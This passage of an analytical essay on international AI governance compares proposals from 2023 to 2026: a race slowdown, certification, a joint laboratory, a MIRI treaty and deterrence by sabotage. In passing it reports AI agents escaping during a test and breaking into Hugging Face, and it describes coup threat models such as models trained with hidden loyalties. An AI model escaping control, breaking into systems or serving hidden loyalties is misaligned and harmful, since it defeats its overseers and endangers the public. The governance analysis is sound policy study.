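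The case for coercion is good when racing helps the racer, detection is unreliable and a lead would be permanent. If racing backfires, trust and verification may be enough. Even in the worst case, the game shows that a penalty is needed, but not that a supranational charter is. Other countries could impose the penalty by closing their markets or refusing to sell chips, as members of the ozone treaty refused to trade banned chemicals with non-members. A charter is necessary only if governments would not impose it on their own, and it works only if somebody can make a superpower accept the result.

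### Amodei's version of the race

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a widely discussed version of the race argument in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial competition can become a race to the bottom and says developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He came to this view because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

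Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with giving outside evaluators employee-level access to each company. Anthropic promised to accept such evaluators whatever its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law requires it. The United States and its allies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance, but no part of the plan would create a body able to bind a state to rules it voted against.

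Competition with China makes it difficult to slow AI development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports the co-founder's view that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and that the United States should restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

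There is a good reason to combine a slowdown with export controls. In the race model with public capabilities, the leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead, so a wider lead makes the winner safer. But this depends on keeping China behind, which gives its government a strong reason to catch up and little reason to sign an agreement. The combination might work for the year or two that Amodei asks for, but it is a poor basis for a lasting agreement.

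In *The Race to What?*, a blog post on the first essay, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He doubts that a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination, since industry, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. In terms of the game, Amodei worries both that a lone racer would get 10 and that it would get much less. The two worries are consistent, but they call for different treaties.

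Some of the evidence concerns what leaders believe. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". A government that thinks this way will race whatever the real payoffs are. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, argues that stressing the Chinese threat makes cooperation harder, and that both sides may more easily agree on what they stand to lose. This advice is sensible if racing would backfire, but a change of tone will not stop governments from racing if they would benefit from it.

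American voters might prefer slower AI development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* by josefely (2026), a guide for general readers, quotes a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The guide nevertheless argues that it would not work if the US slowed down alone, and discusses ways for the two countries to verify each other's slowdown.

Competition between companies is a different problem because OpenAI and Anthropic are both under American law, so Congress could set the same rules for both and punish whoever broke them. In his second essay, Amodei asks for legislation of this kind, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy a rival's safety practices because employees and customers favour them. His main evidence is his own experience of recruiting, which is weak support for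 relying on such pressure when billions of dollars are at stake.

Critics on both left and right dislike a leading company proposing limits on the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that there is a race to the bottom but asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, says that large firms can absorb the cost of rules more easily than newcomers. It also warns that foreign governments in a multinational regime would not be bound by the American Constitution's protection of free speech. Suspicion of Amodei's motives is a good reason to have somebody else write the rules, though it does not show that he is wrong about the danger.

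### Coups without many accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that if AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts, a small group would need far fewer people's cooperation to seize a country. No one has ever done so without help, and the Soviet plotters of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. This reason for outside checks does not depend on a race or on AI escaping control.

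They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace human forces with military AI that obeys him instead of the law. Someone at an AI developer could train hidden loyalties into models that the government and army later install. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, break into computers or build weapons. The three researchers propose rules against AI helping with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to powerful systems so that none has a monopoly.

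Legislatures, courts and national auditors could do most of this. The argument for foreign involvement is that the plotter might be the government itself, which would control the national auditor. Inspectors from other countries could look for hidden loyalties without owing their jobs to that government. Their access would also create a security risk, because a spy could use it. A president planning a coup could expel the inspectors, though the expulsion would at least warn others.

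The argument supports independent checks on whoever has the best AI, but not handing that AI to an international agency, whose director and staff could then abuse it. The more exclusive an agency's capabilities, the more it would need outside checks.

### Caplan on a tyranny that lasts

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about the opposite risk in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. He asked why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last longer. Some lost wars, and others softened after a dictator died, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China after Mao. Their leaders and subjects could also see that freer countries were richer, which made it harder to believe in the system.

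Caplan thought that political unification would make lasting tyranny more likely, because a totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours to envy or lose a war to. He guessed that there was a 5% chance that such a government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. Nobody can test that figure, but the reasoning behind it is fairly strong. It is stronger still if AI can do the work of soldiers and police, because a dictator's successors might then inherit a system that no longer depends on anyone believing in it.

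Supporters of an AI charter can correctly reply that an agency with a few hundred inspectors is not a world government. Caplan's argument has little force against a body that can only visit data centres and report what it finds. It has more force against one that can decide who may build the most capable systems, and most against one that builds them itself. The surveillance Bostrom describes would go further still. He suggests designing such a system so that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use it, but leaves open how likely that is to work.

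Fear of a coup is a reason to let outsiders inspect a country, but anyone who also fears a permanent tyranny has reason not to give that job to a single all-powerful body. Mutual inspection between states that remain independent, much as Deudney recommended for nuclear weapons, is compatible with both concerns. This arrangement would be slower in a crisis than a central authority, which might matter a great deal with AI.

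### Resilience instead of control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of the assumptions behind these proposals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. New methods may appear quickly, but companies need time to turn them into products, and hospitals, banks and armies need longer to reorganise around them. People can use that time to notice faults and write rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, and think a capable system becomes dangerous mainly when people give it power over important things, which they can decline to do.

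They are less worried about races for the same reason. A company that sells an unsafe product usually suffers for it. Cruise, a driverless-taxi firm owned by General Motors, lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. In the game's terms, Cruise raced and got 5. This kind of penalty depends on regulators being able to punish the company and on people being able to trace the harm to it.

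Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the model is the wrong place to control misuse. A persuasive email can be used for marketing or fraud, and the model that writes it lacks the context to distinguish the two, so email filters and banks have to catch the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful models. As the cost of building a given model falls, enforcement would have to reach more people. The few approved developers would gain great power, and a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who relied on it. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences and institutions and increasing the variety of systems so that society can absorb harm and recover.

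Resilience has a political advantage over control because a country can repair its own software or improve its own hospitals without anyone's consent, and a holdout cannot undo the work. Under a system of control, a single country that stays outside can defeat the scheme by building the forbidden model. If resilience is enough, nations need to share information and perhaps money, but they hardly need a binding treaty, let alone a supranational body.

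One reply is that some attacks do harm faster than people can recover from them. A company can repair a software flaw in days, but the first COVID-19 vaccine to finish large trials won approval almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. An engineered virus could kill millions in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the attacker still needs materials and a laboratory, and that governments can intervene there without controlling AI models. This is true, but how much protection it offers depends on how easy it becomes to get the materials and do the laboratory work.

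The 2026 incidents are another reason to doubt the normal-technology view, though they do not refute it entirely. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, before the company had sold anyone a product containing them, so slow adoption by customers did not protect anyone. Amodei's claim that AI now speeds up its own development also challenges the expectation that people will have decades to adapt, although much of his evidence comes from companies with an interest in the claim. Alberto notes that the incidents may reflect ordinary negligence, and OpenAI's staff did let the test continue after an alarm. Ordinary safety law deals with negligence, but only if it covers work inside the laboratory as well as the products a company sells.

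Davidson and his colleagues give a third answer. If three or four companies already hold the most capable systems, power stays concentrated even if no public authority is created. Narayanan and Kapoor would respond by spreading access, including through models that anyone can download. Wider access makes a coup harder but misuse easier, so the choice depends on which a person fears more.

The two sides agree more on particular measures than on the general theory. Bostrom recommends starting with limited steps, such as closer checks on buyers of laboratory supplies and better monitoring of disease outbreaks. These steps fit a policy of resilience, and national governments can begin them without a charter. Bostrom adds that they cover only some of the possible dangers and may not work for long. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, but they would still not build a world authority to guard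 against the remaining dangers.

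## Designs for an international AI institution, and for doing without one, 2023–2026

From 2023, people who wanted a common authority for AI published designs for one, while others described how the world could manage without it. The plans are easiest to compare by who belongs, what members decide and by what vote, how they check and enforce their decisions, and how a member leaves. Most designs covered inspection in far more detail than voting or exit, although both have caused problems under existing agreements. The World Trade Organization's appeals system broke down when members failed to reach the consensus needed to appoint judges, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon after leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

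### Inspecting projects and certifying countries

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. *Governance of superintelligence* proposed putting every project above a threshold of capability or computing power under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards and limit how they released their models. Companies could follow such rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could later write them into law. The three men wanted the authority to focus on dangers to human survival and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to national governments.

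The post does not say who would govern the agency, how they would vote or what would happen to a country that refused to join. The nuclear comparison also fits badly, because the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their own plants the IAEA may inspect. An AI agency that made the same exception for the leading powers would miss almost all frontier AI. The agency would also need a treaty that set the rules its inspectors checked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a plan by Belfield that would add a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, along with domestic rules tied to computing power and an American-led partnership with companies.

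Two months after the OpenAI post, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed the jobs an international body might do and divided them among four institutions. Several contributors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such bodies would oversee. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. That panel's latest assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, but there was far less research on the dangers of advanced AI. An AI Safety Project would gather researchers and computing power in one place, like the physics laboratory CERN, but it might not get access to companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the firms building them.

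A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI and share it with countries that private firms serve badly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. It could also offer membership as a reward for accepting safety rules. But a model powerful enough to be worth sharing may also be dangerous if misused, and poor countries often lack the schools, power supply and businesses needed to use it.

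The fourth institution, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, comes closest to a regulator. It would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check compliance through states' own reports, audits of national regulators, or inspections of large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as the checks become more intrusive. They leave the voting rule open. On membership, they point out that a small club of like-minded countries can decide quickly but may struggle to bring in others later.

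Robert Trager, one of Ho's co-authors, led another team that studied how to make states join. Their paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), proposes an organisation that certifies countries instead of companies or models. Its auditors would check whether a country's regulation of civilian AI met a common standard. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country specialised chips. Certification could require a country to apply these trade limits.

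Trager's team modeled its certification proposal on civil aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The task force has only about forty members and its standards are not legally binding, but some 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them because banks avoid places on its blacklist. Certification would work similarly to the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members, and would not require the power to outvote any country.

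The scheme is strong against a small country that hopes to attract careless developers. It is much weaker against the United States. Customers everywhere depend on American models and chips, so a ban would hurt the countries imposing it. Customs officers would also find it hard to tell which AI had helped design a car or write an invoice. Because the scheme covers only civilian AI, a government could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

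### Building the most advanced AI together

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed to end the race to build advanced AI by allowing only one developer. Under their *Multinational AGI Consortium*, or MAGIC, member states would forbid all other work on advanced AI and pay for a single, highly secure laboratory whose benefits they would share. Companies could continue to make narrow systems, such as tools for reading medical scans. The plan resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, which would have owned the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The paper expressly sets aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

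Whoever controlled this laboratory would have the most capable AI in the world and no competitor. The laboratory's voting rule would therefore matter more than in any other design, yet the proposal contains little detail about it. The director would also be well placed to stage an AI-enabled coup.

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, suggest a less exclusive joint project, modelled on Intelsat. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. The United States and mostly friendly countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but on important questions it needed partners holding another 12.5%. As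 more countries joined, the American share fell, and a new agreement in the early 1970s capped any member's vote at 40%. Members could leave on three months' notice.

Weighted votes give the United States enough influence to make joining attractive, which voting by country or by population does not. The allies get some control over a project that Washington might otherwise run alone. They would also bring Dutch and Japanese companies that make equipment chip factories cannot do without.

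But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two satellite networks did no harm, and people could telephone through either, but two AGI projects, one led by the United States and one by China, would be a race between blocs. The Intelsat model addresses well the fear that one country or company will hold all the power within an alliance, but it does little about competition with those outside it.

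### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, has published the most detailed design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles that would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. It builds on the argument of MIRI's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China might gain perhaps a couple of years before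 somebody else did, so the agreement has to cover the world.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can measure that in advance, so the rules instead limit the computing power used to train a model, counted in arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. They would also ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

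These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the ceiling, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could go on using those models but could not improve them much. Officials could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

The agreement would also require any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move them to a larger centre and use them remotely.

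Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with around 10,000 such chips from their buildings and electricity use. They are unsure about centres with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. At the same speed, a hidden group of 1,000 chips would reach the banned level in about twelve days. To find these smaller groups, members would search sales records, question technicians, protect whistleblowers and track new chips from the factory. There are few factories to monitor, since one Taiwanese company makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips and one Dutch company makes the machines that print them.

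Inspectors would use cameras in declared facilities, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the work that operators reported. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run in writing, after seeing all its code and having supervised access to its data. An American company could therefore need a Chinese official's signature to train a model using about a third as much computation as a Chinese company used for a model it released in 2024.

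The approved list exists because better methods can replace chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips today would have to drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, help people hide training by spreading it across many sites, or produce more efficient AI chips.

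### Two ways of running the same halt

MIRI has published two versions of the draft treaty, with similar technical rules but very different governing structures. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member state has one vote. Its executive council would have fifteen seats, ten elected by the members and five held by the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most council decisions would need a simple majority, with no veto. The agency would therefore be supranational, since eight council members could order an inspection in the United States or China even if that country voted against it.

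Scher and colleagues replace this with a council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. Other governments could join the council if its members admitted them. The two powers alone would appoint the director, set policy and amend the agreement. A country such as Japan or Brazil would be bound by rules that the United States and China could change without its consent. The institution would be supranational for every country except the two that run it. It would also be more one-sided than the Security Council, whose permanent members need votes from elected members to act.

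The change is understandable, since neither power is likely to let other countries outvote it on its own security, but it weakens enforcement. Inspecting a suspected secret site would require the council's consensus, so the United States could block an inspection in Nevada and China could block one in Sichuan. Bernard Baruch had insisted in 1946 that no veto should protect a violator, and this draft gives a veto to the two most likely violators. Apart from the inspectors who would remain at declared sites and its own satellites and spies, each power could rely only on threats against the other.

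The two-power version is quicker to change. Both versions let the director tighten a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the council would have to confirm the change, but in the book's version a single member can block an amendment to the treaty by voting against it. The same rule let Rhode Island block reform of the Articles of Confederation.

### Outsiders, force and leaving

Under the draft, countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them without special permission. Members would also deny that outsiders had any right to own large groups of chips. These restrictions give countries a strong incentive to join, since members could keep running existing models under supervision. If an outsider or a member seemed to be working towards superintelligence, any member could respond. The responding country should normally try sanctions, visa bans and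 an appeal to the Security Council first. After that, the draft allows "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

The draft requires an attacker to have credible evidence, use no more force than necessary, announce what would make it stop, and take no territory. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. But under the two-power version, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

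Scher and colleagues justify such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A country that never signed the treaty has also not consented to such attacks. The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium plant, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case, strong states attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so these precedents are weak evidence of what would happen if the violator were the United States or China.

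A member may leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, the same formula as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that year it has to hand over or disable its larger groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it remains open to attack afterwards. A small country could hardly refuse these terms, but nobody could make a superpower comply, so Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's chips.

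Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that four months' notice of withdrawal would be enough, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long and members must be free to respond if an outsider starts building one. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke's notice period is meant to let loyal members keep their lead over an outsider, while Scher and colleagues want time to disarm a member that is leaving.

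Finke also asks how such an agreement should end if it succeeds. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed included conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. A fixed expiry date would be easy to verify, but developers would spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could decide when AI had become safe, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. This is sensible but postpones the hardest negotiation until after countries have accepted the restrictions.

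### Objections to the halt

Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for their plan. They say leaders who understood the danger would find the will, so their case depends almost entirely on whether the danger is as they describe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that even if superintelligence would be catastrophic, it does not follow that a treaty is the best way to prevent it or that governments must sign one now, and that the book argues for those two steps much less fully.

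In a conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues argue for acting early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, chips keep spreading, and governments may start building secret facilities. To people who would rather strengthen society's defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, they reply that some attacks, perhaps biological ones, may always be cheaper than the defence, and that attackers may have the better tools for a while even where defence eventually wins. This is a good reason not to rely on those defences alone, but it does not prove that a worldwide halt is necessary.

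*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the international proposals depend on verification tools that "do not yet exist at governance grade", such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. This practical objection holds for plans to monitor chips remotely. It is less damaging to MIRI's draft, which would begin with people and cameras on site and switch off chips that nobody could check. MIRI expects secure remote monitoring to take two to five years to develop.

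Research is harder to inspect than chips. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff by MIRI's estimate, few enough to keep track of, but developing a new method may take only a few people and ordinary computers. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the researcher's own government could sit in, so a scientist who knew of a secret state project would have to reveal it in front of that state's officials. The draft also provides for anonymous channels and asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a later MIRI paper, covers how to verify a research ban but deliberately leaves open what the ban should cover. In the United States, a ban on publishing could also face a constitutional challenge. The government has long claimed that some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never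 ruled on that claim.

People who fear tyranny will object to a system that tracks researchers and concentrates chips in monitored places. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse it, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might otherwise end up controlling superintelligence. Their argument holds if superintelligence is close and its owners can control it. If it is far off, researchers would be under surveillance long before the danger existed.

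The most serious difficulty, which has grown since the draft was written, may be that it provides for close monitoring of training but much less monitoring of inference, the ordinary running of models. As of August 2025, existing models did not seem capable of bringing superintelligence much closer through inference alone. Its authors warned that a model able to automate AI research would change this and require governments to control inference much more invasively. If Amodei is right that AI now does a growing share of AI research, halting new training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to know what existing models were working on.

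### The designs compared

| Design | Who belongs | What it decides | By what vote | Checks and enforcement | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI leaders' agency | Not stated | Safety rules for projects above a threshold | Not stated | Inspections, audits, limits on release | Not stated |
| Governance Organization of Ho and colleagues | All states, or a smaller club first | Safety standards | Left open | Self-reporting, audits or inspections; access to AI or chips as a reward | Not stated |
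| Trager's certification | States that meet the standard | Standards for national regulation of civilian AI | Left to the founders | Audits of states; limits on imports and chip exports | Loss of certification and trade |
| MAGIC | States that sign | How to build the only advanced AI | Left to the founders | A ban on all other advanced projects | Not stated |
| Intelsat model | The United States and partners that invest | How to run a joint project | By investment | Joint ownership | Three months' notice in Intelsat |
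| Treaty on the book's website | All states that sign | Training limits, chips, research | Mostly a majority of a 15-seat council | Inspections, sanctions, force | Twelve months, and surrender of chips |
| Two-power version by Scher and colleagues | All states that sign, led by the United States and China | The same | Agreement of both powers | The same, but either power can block an inspection | The same |

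The plans that give an institution real power over frontier AI either let a majority overrule a superpower or let the superpowers run the institution. Trade limits require neither because each country enforces them itself, but this also makes them weakest against the largest markets.

### The treaty governments actually wrote

While researchers drafted these plans, diplomats negotiated something more modest, the first international treaty on AI with binding duties. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Governments outside Europe can join, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union were among the first to sign.

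Members must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess risks, keep records that let people challenge decisions made with AI, provide a way to complain, and tell people when they are dealing with a machine, where appropriate. They must also consider whether some uses need a pause or a ban, but the convention does not impose one. Each member decides how to put these duties into national law, and the convention does not limit how powerful a model may be.

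The convention excludes national defence and does not require members to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government can apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or choose other measures to the same end. This compromise helped keep the United States in the negotiations, but it lets two members treat the same company quite differently.

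Members report to a conference of all the parties, and each must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The convention has no international inspectors or fines, and a member can leave on three months' notice. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and had not taken effect a year after it opened for signature. It may help someone who has lost a benefit or a job to an unfair algorithm, but it offers very little protection against a race to build superintelligence, because its exemptions cover most of the places where such a race would happen.

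### Why the UN's advisers did not ask for an agency

In the same month, a group of 39 experts advising the UN Secretary-General published *Governing AI for Humanity*. They considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one for the time being. Instead, they proposed a light structure that could start quickly and connect existing efforts: a scientific panel (which now exists), regular talks between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a fund, help with skills and data, and a small office in the UN Secretariat.

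The advisers were cautious partly because experts disagreed about the risks, and governments that do not agree on a danger are unlikely to create an inspectorate for it. They also worried about participation. Only seven countries belonged to every one of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, and 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none. A strong agency founded then would probably have followed the wishes of the few countries already involved.

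The advisers wrote that states might need a stronger institution, able to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They set no test for when that point had come, so both supporters and opponents of an agency can cite the report. Supporters can argue that the agent break-ins of 2026 met the condition, and opponents can argue that they were a failure of company management.

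### Many institutions and no centre

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, doubted that governments would ever build a single institution for AI. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they expected, and largely accepted, what political scientists call a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with none in charge of the others. Climate policy has one, which includes a UN treaty, development banks, city networks and agreements between a few large emitters.

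The first argument for this arrangement is that comparing medical software, sharing computing power with poor countries and restraining autonomous weapons require different experts and different members. Engineers from rival countries can work together in a standards body even when their diplomats are not speaking. If one institution fails or a great power leaves it, the others continue. Work can also begin before countries agree on how many votes China gets.

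The main criticism is that strong states and companies can choose the forum that suits them and ignore the rest, a practice known as forum shopping. Gaps can also persist because no institution is responsible for filling them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) weighs these problems against the risk that a central body would be slow and brittle, and concludes that locking in a badly designed centre could be worse than fragmentation. This is a fair warning against founding an agency in haste, but it is less reassuring when one careless developer can endanger everyone.

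The public learned a good deal about the Hugging Face break-in from such a patchwork, but no international institution had the right to enter OpenAI's laboratory or stop the next test. This looseness is probably an advantage for technical standards or help to poorer countries. A regime complex can also include a strict treaty between a few states, so states that choose a regime complex would still have to decide whether frontier AI needs such a treaty.

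### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a way to restrain the great powers without any common authority. They argue that a government that sees a rival close to dominance through AI will sabotage the rival's project, since it would be in danger whether the rival kept control of its system or lost it. Each government knows this and so has a reason not to seek dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

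The sabotage could start with spying and secret interference in a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres or their power supply. Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals are already in roughly this position. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance what they would do, building large data centres away from cities, and letting each other see enough to avoid mistakes. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, a goal the United States and China share.

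Deterrence of this kind needs no treaty, vote or court, and no country can withdraw from it, so it avoids most of the political obstacles to a charter. In the game between two racing states, sabotage is a penalty that does not depend on a third party.

The main criticism of deterring rivals by threatening to attack their AI projects is that it gives governments no way to detect when an attack is warranted. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run that would give its owner a decisive lead may look much like one that would produce a better chatbot. A government that waits for certainty may act too late, and one that acts on suspicion may start a needless war. Progress can also come from a new method, which no missile can destroy, and a developer with several data centres may survive the loss of one. The weaker power might strike early because it expects its chances to get worse.

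Scher and colleagues rely on much the same threat if a superpower breaks their agreement, but they would put inspectors in the data centres first, so that governments would have better evidence than rumour. Hendrycks and his co-authors want transparency too, and the more of it governments arrange, the more deterrence resembles an agreement with inspections. The 2026 incidents add a different danger, that of mistaking an accident for sabotage. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to connect it to its own agents. If such agents broke into a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing would have to decide which it was, probably with less information than OpenAI had and after being told to expect sabotage.

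## The proposal to repeat the 1787 convention for AI, 2023–2026

Most designs for an AI institution describe what it would do but include little about who would write its charter. A few campaigners begin with that question, and want countries to hold a convention for AI like the one that drafted the United States Constitution. They often cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who mentioned the idea on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

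Altman and Fridman were discussing what a chatbot should refuse to say. Altman described a "dream scenario" in which everyone on earth would have a thoughtful conversation about where to set the system's limits. They would hold "something like the US Constitutional Convention" and agree on overall rules, which OpenAI and other developers would build into their products. Within those rules, countries could set their own limits on speech, and users could adjust a model further.

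He called this process "impractical as stated" almost at once, according to a transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast, and asked what could come close to it. He also said that handing the job to the United Nations and accepting whatever came back would not work, because OpenAI was responsible for its product and knew more about what was coming. His remark was about how to choose an AI's values, and he did not mention a treaty or an inspectorate. Two months later, he and two colleagues proposed an international agency, but they wanted national governments to decide what an AI may say.

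### Guerreschi and Savio's plan

Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist and technology entrepreneur, read much more into the remark. In *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (October 2023), he wrote that Altman had called for a global constituent assembly, a body that drafts a constitution. He proposed that a group of varied countries agree by the end of 2024 on rules for electing such an assembly, which would sit in Geneva for two months in 2025. The United States and China could take part only if both accepted.

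Guerreschi and Savio (2024) wrote the best-known version of the plan. Their essay proposes repeating, on a global scale, the 1786 Annapolis meeting that called the Philadelphia convention. They argue that almost every state, including Brazil, India and Germany, is powerless over AI on its own, and that the United States and China cannot stop dangerous AI from spreading even if they work together. Under the plan, as few as seven states from different parts of the world would design a process and gradually attract dozens more. These states would convene an assembly with a fixed mandate, and its charter would become binding once 65% of the participating states had ratified it. The United States and China could join at any time, on equal terms or with somewhat more say than the others.

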